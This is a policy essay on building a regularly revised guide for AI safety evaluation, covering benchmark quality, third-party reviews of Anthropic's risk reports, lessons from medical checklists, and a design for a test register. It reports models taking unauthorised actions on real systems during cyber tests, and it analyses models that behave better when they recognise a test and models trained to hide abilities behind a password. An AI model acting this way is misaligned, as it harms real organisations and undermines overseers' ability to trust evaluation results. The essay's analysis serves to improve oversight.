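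**Users followed informal rules that the guidance never contained.** The Green Book never set a minimum benefit-cost ratio (BCR), and the OECD's agreement never required regulators to ignore academic studies. Users added both rules because they made decisions simpler. Editing the text can't remove a rule that isn't in it, so the guidance's owner has to find out what users believe and then contradict it. The Treasury did this in 2026 when it told officials not to use thresholds. It also plans to change the forms departments use to bid for money, which is probably more important, because officials will keep using thresholds if the forms have a box marked "BCR", whatever the manual says.

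### Easy to update, easy to bend

Making guidance easy to update can conflict with protecting it from capture. Circular A-4 is near the easily updated extreme, and the OECD guidelines are near the other. OMB can change its circular without a vote in Congress, which let it correct the discount rate in 2023 but also let Trump use a single clause to undo both the correction and the timetable for future updates.

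A new OECD project needs the agreement of all 38 member countries. No single government or company can push a test through, but any one country can stop it. If each had only a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the probability of at least one objection would be

1 − 0.98^38 ≈ 54%

Requiring unanimity is therefore much better at blocking harmful changes to the guidelines than at preventing harmful delays. It may even help an interested party keep an old test, since that party has to persuade only one government to object.

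Some obstacles slow revision without protecting anything. Trump's ten-for-one rule on repealing regulations also covers guidance documents, according to the definition in the Federal Register, with exceptions for subjects such as national security. An agency that wants to replace outdated guidance may therefore have to repeal ten other rules or documents, even if nothing is wrong with them.

It is easier to protect guidance from capture and still keep it current if different parts of a manual have different rules for changing them. A growth rate or a return on government debt comes from published data, so an official can update it by a fixed method and anyone can check the result. A new laboratory test needs trials, which take time. Ministers should decide openly how much weight to give to poorer people. Problems arise when all three are in one document and either the same person can change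 all of it or nobody can change any of it.

The new British arrangement for the discount rate goes some way towards this. Ministers have promised a review every five years and can reject its advice, but they would have to do so in public. The promise is easy to break. Parliament could make the review a legal duty without setting the rate in law, so ministers could still change the rate but would have to hold the review. Someone would still have to enforce that duty. The US Congress set EPA a deadline for new hormone tests, and EPA missed it by years.

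## What a living guide to AI safety evaluation could and could not fix

A regularly revised guide could correct some common faults in AI testing fairly quickly, because evaluators already know how to fix them. It could do less about models that behave differently when they detect a test, and very little about a company that gives testers poor access or hasn't decided which result would make it delay a release.

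### How good the evaluations are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how the researchers defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure.

| What the researchers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
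| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used an AI judge for at least some of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, especially in tests of alignment, where researchers may disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get.

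The percentages are rough, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of these benchmarks were also research tools, not tests for deciding whether to release a model. But disagreement between readers is unlikely to explain why so few papers dealt with uncertainty.

Companies' own reports also leave a lot out. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 30 developers had disclosed how many test questions their models might have seen in training. Only nine had published either the figures or the training data that outsiders would need to calculate them. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than testing, gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100.

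The most detailed outside checks concern one company, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion.

METR then reviewed two sections of the next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They thought Anthropic was probably right that this risk was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods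 would detect a higher risk.

In the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to a likely source of doubt: Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

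Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Still, in both autumn reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk while doubting part of the argument for it. Companies without such a review could have the same weaknesses or worse ones.

### Faults that evaluators can fix now

Missing margins of error are the easiest fault to fix. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. A later model that did the same in five of 43 runs would look much safer, but the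 difference could easily be due to chance.

Undocumented elicitation is nearly as easy to fix. NIST and the Network already recommend recording most of the details, so evaluators mainly need a stronger reason to do it. A guide could also make recording them easier by including a one-page form.

Checking an AI judge against human scores, as the Network advises, takes fairly few answers. If the judge wrongly accepts about 10% of bad answers, evaluators can estimate that error to within 5 percentage points from

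n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 138

answers that people have marked as bad. This is a few days' work for a specialist, and the guide could require evaluators to repeat it whenever they change the judge.

Answer keys need checking too, since errors in them made almost every agent in the Princeton University study look worse at predicting its own failures than it was. The researchers also recommend testing agents with reworded instructions, because agents that handle a broken connection well may still fail when someone phrases the same request differently.

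The last fault in this group is poor isolation of the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A tester could catch such a mistake by trying to reach an outside address before each run.

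Finding the damage afterwards was much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other cases of similar severity.

### Faults that need better science

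A guide can't yet tell evaluators how to measure what a model would do if it believed nobody was testing it. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in a share u of the situations it thinks are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, evaluators will observe

observed rate = (1 − a) × u

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Forbidden actions in the test | Forbidden actions in real use |
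|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 95% | 1% | 20% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. A company that saw the test figure fall from 20% to 4% could not tell whether training had made the model safer or the model had become better at recognising tests. More runs would make the 4% figure more precise, but the company still could not tell which had happened.

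UK AISI and Anthropic have had this disagreement about real models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

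*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this problem extends to the whole subject of losing control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, says there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to score well.

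A guide that endorsed one propensity test today could give a weak method official status. A guide could still tell evaluators not to treat a low rate of bad behaviour as proof of good intentions. Its owner could also rank the open questions by importance, which might help research funders decide what to pay for.

### Faults outside method

Good methods are of little use to testers who can't see the evidence or to readers who can't check it. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed during the autumn. For the misalignment review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, though it made no redactions. On 15 October the company announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

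For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a guide could make such a table standard.

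METR's independence is also in dispute. The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A guide could require testers to disclose such ties, but testers would still need independent funding, and only legislators could give them a legal right of access.

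Time is another limit. On 5 November, METR published its view of Anthropic's models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that regular assessments of a whole company looked more promising than assessing each model at release. Regular assessments would ease the deadline pressure on testers, but a dangerous model could be in use for months before the next assessment.

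Finally, someone has to decide which result would stop a release. Anthropic's August report includes a section on changes to its threshold for automated AI research, and METR thought the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold in force at the time. A guide could recommend that companies publish the threshold before they test and explain any later change. If the guide set the threshold itself, it would become a decision rule, and companies would have much more reason to try to influence it.

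### What a checklist did for medical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether guidance improves reporting. CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996, lists what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. Many journals endorse it, though some only recommend it to authors.

In a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. They combined 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

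The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor might steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Researchers described it adequately in 45% of trials in endorsing journals and 22% of trials in other journals. Endorsing the checklist was associated with much better reporting, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still did not adequately describe one of its most important items.

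None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and only four of the 53 publications that reported them adjusted for other differences between the journals. A journal that endorses a checklist may also have more careful editors, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without CONSORT.

It is harder still to show that better reporting led to better trials. Dechartres and colleagues (2017) studied 20,920 trials in Cochrane reviews and found that both poor reporting and inadequate methods became less common over time, especially in how researchers randomised patients. That fits the idea that having to describe a method makes researchers more likely to use a good one. But training, ethics committees and trial registration changed over the same years, so the study can't show that CONSORT caused the improvement.

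An AI checklist would probably have a similar effect. More evaluators would report margins of error and settings, and some would improve their tests because they had to describe them. Many would still leave out the difficult items unless someone refused reports that omitted them.

### How other guidance stays current

The UK Department for Transport updates its Transport Analysis Guidance, the detailed manual behind transport business cases, in scheduled releases, usually in May and November. It announces many changes in advance as "forthcoming", so a team halfway through a business case can check whether a new value would alter its conclusions before the change takes effect. The department also lets teams update their work in proportion to how much a change matters.

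Advance notice of changes to guidance suits a railway that will last for decades, but an AI guide would also need a way to make urgent changes, because waiting would be dangerous if the answers to a test had leaked.

To measure how fast medical guidelines go out of date, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) asked experts about 17 guidelines from an American health agency and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and they could not reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended checking guidelines every three years.

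AI tests can age much faster. METR warned that its time-horizon tasks were unreliable for the longest tasks only 14 months after it introduced the measure, about a fifth of the time in which half of the medical guidelines went out of date. One test can't establish a typical lifespan, but it gives a rough idea of the timetable a guide would need. If half of all recommended tests went out of date every 14 months, at a steady rate, the share that had expired by the next check would be

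1 − 0.5^(m/14)

where m is the number of months between checks.

| Time between checks | Tests out of date by the next check |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 45% |
| 3 years | 83% |

Revising the guide once a year would be too slow for a list of tests, though it may be fast enough for advice on how to choose a sample or check an AI judge.

Some medical guidelines already work at this speed by updating individual recommendations instead of whole documents. The World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs recommended the antibody treatment casirivimab-imdevimab for some patients in September 2021, and another antibody, sotrovimab, in January 2022. In September 2022 it strongly advised against both, because laboratory evidence suggested they no longer worked against the variants then circulating. The original trial results were still correct,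 but the virus had changed, much as a new model can make a sound benchmark useless.

Keeping a living guide up to date needs steady funding. Australia's COVID-19 evidence taskforce updated its recommendations weekly at first, but stopped updating them in 2023 when its funding ended.

### A design for the guide

An AI guide could combine these approaches by having a different timetable for each part.

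| Part | Example | Revision | If nobody revises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | State the question before testing | Every five years | It stays in force |
| Method chapters | How to check an AI judge | Yearly, with three months' notice | It stays in force with a public "overdue" label |
| Register of tests and settings | A hacking test, with its version, tools and number of attempts | Every six months, with urgent suspensions within days | The entry expires |

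The expiry dates matter most. The Green Book's growth figure stayed in force because nobody had to do anything to keep it, whereas an entry in the register would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked. An interested party could exploit this by delaying the renewal of a test it disliked. The editor should therefore be able to extend an entry once, for three months, and publish the reason.

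The guide needs one public body in charge, with a named editor and a budget for revisions, because the group behind the Aqua Book had no capacity for revisions. Several members of the Network could share control through an editorial board, which would make it harder for one government to suppress a chapter. The board should decide by majority so that no member has a veto. Legislators in the owner's country could also make the timetable legally binding.

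The editor should publish every comment on a draft, along with a reply, leaving out only dangerous details. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, already publishes comments and replies. Readers could then see when a company had asked for a change and whether the editor had a good reason to accept it.

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of a guideline panel, that the chair have none, and that funders play no part in writing the guideline. An AI guide could adopt the same rules. Employees of AI companies know a lot about testing and should be able to give evidence, but they should not vote on tests that their employer's models must take. The rule should also cover testers who depend on those companies for access. That would exclude many of the best-qualified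 people, so the board may have to let some of them advise without a vote.

To avoid the filtering that happened with BPA, the guide should state that a test does not have to be in the register to count as evidence. Anyone who sets aside a result from an unregistered test should have to identify a fault in the test. The first evidence that a model is dangerous may well come from a researcher with a new method, or from an accident.

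### One entry from adoption to retirement

An imaginary hacking test shows how the register would work. It has 300 tasks, in which an agent tries to break into simulated company networks.

1. In January a university team proposes the test. It submits the times that human experts took, the error rate of the automatic scoring and the results of five runs per task on four models.
2. In February two other laboratories repeat the test. One gets scores 9 points lower and traces the gap to a shorter time limit, so the editor adds the time limit to the required settings.
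3. In March an AI company objects that the tasks are unrealistic. The editor agrees about 20 of them, removes them and publishes the exchange.
4. In April the board adopts the test until October. The entry says which claims the test can support: a low score is evidence that a model can't carry out this kind of attack alone, but a high score doesn't establish that it could attack a well-defended company.
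5. In July an agent uses the test's internet connection to reach a real system. Within two days the editor suspends that setting and tells everyone who has registered as a user. Earlier results stay valid, with a note about the setting.
6. In October the best models score 88%. The board renews the entry for six months but warns that the test will soon be unable to separate the leading models.
7. In February the best models score 97%. The board stops recommending the test for leading models, but keeps it for smaller ones.
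8. In April the entry expires. It moves to a public archive, so a reader of an old report can find out what the score meant when the company published it.

The fifth step has a precedent. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's hacking tests when Mythos 5 took its unsanctioned actions, but UK AISI has since changed that default. With a shared register, other testers could have learned of the change at once.

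Incident reports would be useful for choosing new tests as well as for urgent suspensions. The Princeton researchers point to American aviation, where pilots and others can report safety problems anonymously, and suggest that NIST use structured reports of AI failures in the same way. If reports kept describing a kind of failure that no registered test covered, the editor would know to commission a test for it next.

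### The case against

A guide could give false assurance. A company could follow every step, get a reassuring result and say that it had met an international standard, even though nobody knew how its model behaved outside tests. The better known the guide became, the more convincing that statement would sound. Requiring each entry to list the claims a test can't support would help, but companies could still omit that list when they publicize their results.

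Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" companies, because their safety claims are too vague to verify and scientists do not yet agree on how to test them. She would rather have outsiders investigate important questions and publish as much evidence as possible. That would let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists with different incentives, and allow the public to judge the evaluators. Her argument is a good one against a fixed standard, but less so against a register whose entries expire and are published with the evidence for them. It still suggests that the first edition should be short.

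A guide could also lead everyone to use the same weak tests. If five companies use different tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If all five use the same test, the chance that they all miss the danger could be as high as 20%. Real tests share many weaknesses, so using different ones would help less than this calculation suggests, but it would still help. The problem already exists without a guide. About 43% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier ones, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The register should therefore list several tests for each danger, and evaluators should have to add at least one of their own.

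The owner could publish the method with sample questions and keep the rest private to stop developers from training on them. Outside scientists could check the private questions. Small testers would then need access to those questions, and the owner would have to decide whom to trust.

A living guide could help or hurt competition. Large companies can afford to follow revisions, comment on drafts and rerun tests every six months, but small ones may struggle. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) notes that governments can use technical standards to protect a market from outsiders. But she also points out that one widely accepted standard cuts costs, especially for small and medium-sized firms, because they don't have to satisfy several. A guide would be fairer if its strictest parts applied only to developers of the most capable models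 and its software were free.

### Measuring the guide's own effect

The owners of the older manuals rarely planned to find out whether their advice worked. Lane, an economist, describes how to find out whether formal AI standards work, and most of her approach would also suit a guide. NIST published her report in January 2026 but does not necessarily endorse her views. Her approach had long been used in medicine and social policy, but nobody had yet applied it to standards.

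Anyone assessing whether the guide works would start with a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which it is supposed to have an effect. The steps might be that AI evaluators read the guide, test models differently, produce more accurate results, and help companies and governments make better decisions. Each step needs its own measure, because evaluators could read the guide and change their tests without getting more accurate results.

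Lane suggests several signs of adoption: downloads, citations, surveys of likely users, and checks of whether published work follows the standard. Downloads and citations are easy to count but show only that people know about the guide. Published reports are better evidence of adoption, and they can be scored with the questions that Bean and colleagues asked.

Researchers would next need to estimate what would have happened without the guide. Suppose the share of reports with a margin of error rises from 16% to 50% among evaluators who adopt the guide, and from 16% to 30% among similar evaluators who don't. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 20 percentage points, a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers would need about 140 reports in each of the four groups (adopters and non-adopters, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting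 an effect of that size. There are enough academic benchmark papers for this, but the leading companies publish far fewer safety reports than that. Lane accepts that an evaluation may be impossible when there are too few cases, and says that case studies can still help explain what worked.

Careful evaluators are likely to adopt the guide first, so self-selection would remain a problem even with a large sample. The guide's owner could reduce this problem by publishing the method chapters in random order. If reports improved first on the subjects of the early chapters, the guide would be a more likely cause than a general rise in standards. A handful of chapters would provide only suggestive evidence.

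These comparisons measure reporting, but a randomised experiment could measure whether the guide leads to better tests. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so they know what a good evaluation should find. They could give such a model to many teams and the guide to a random half of them. If 40% of teams without the guide and 70% of teams with it found the ability, about 40 teams in each half would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would directly test whether following the advice produces more accurate answers, although an ability hidden this way is only a stand-in for a real one.

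Nobody could tell within a useful time whether the guide had met its final goal of reducing disasters. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce results, though she thinks AI's rapid pace could bring them sooner. She recommends that independent outsiders evaluate the intervention and collect data before it begins. Evaluators can still score published reports later, but companies may not keep the logs of how they tested their models, so the guide's owner would have to secure access to the logs before releasing the first edition.
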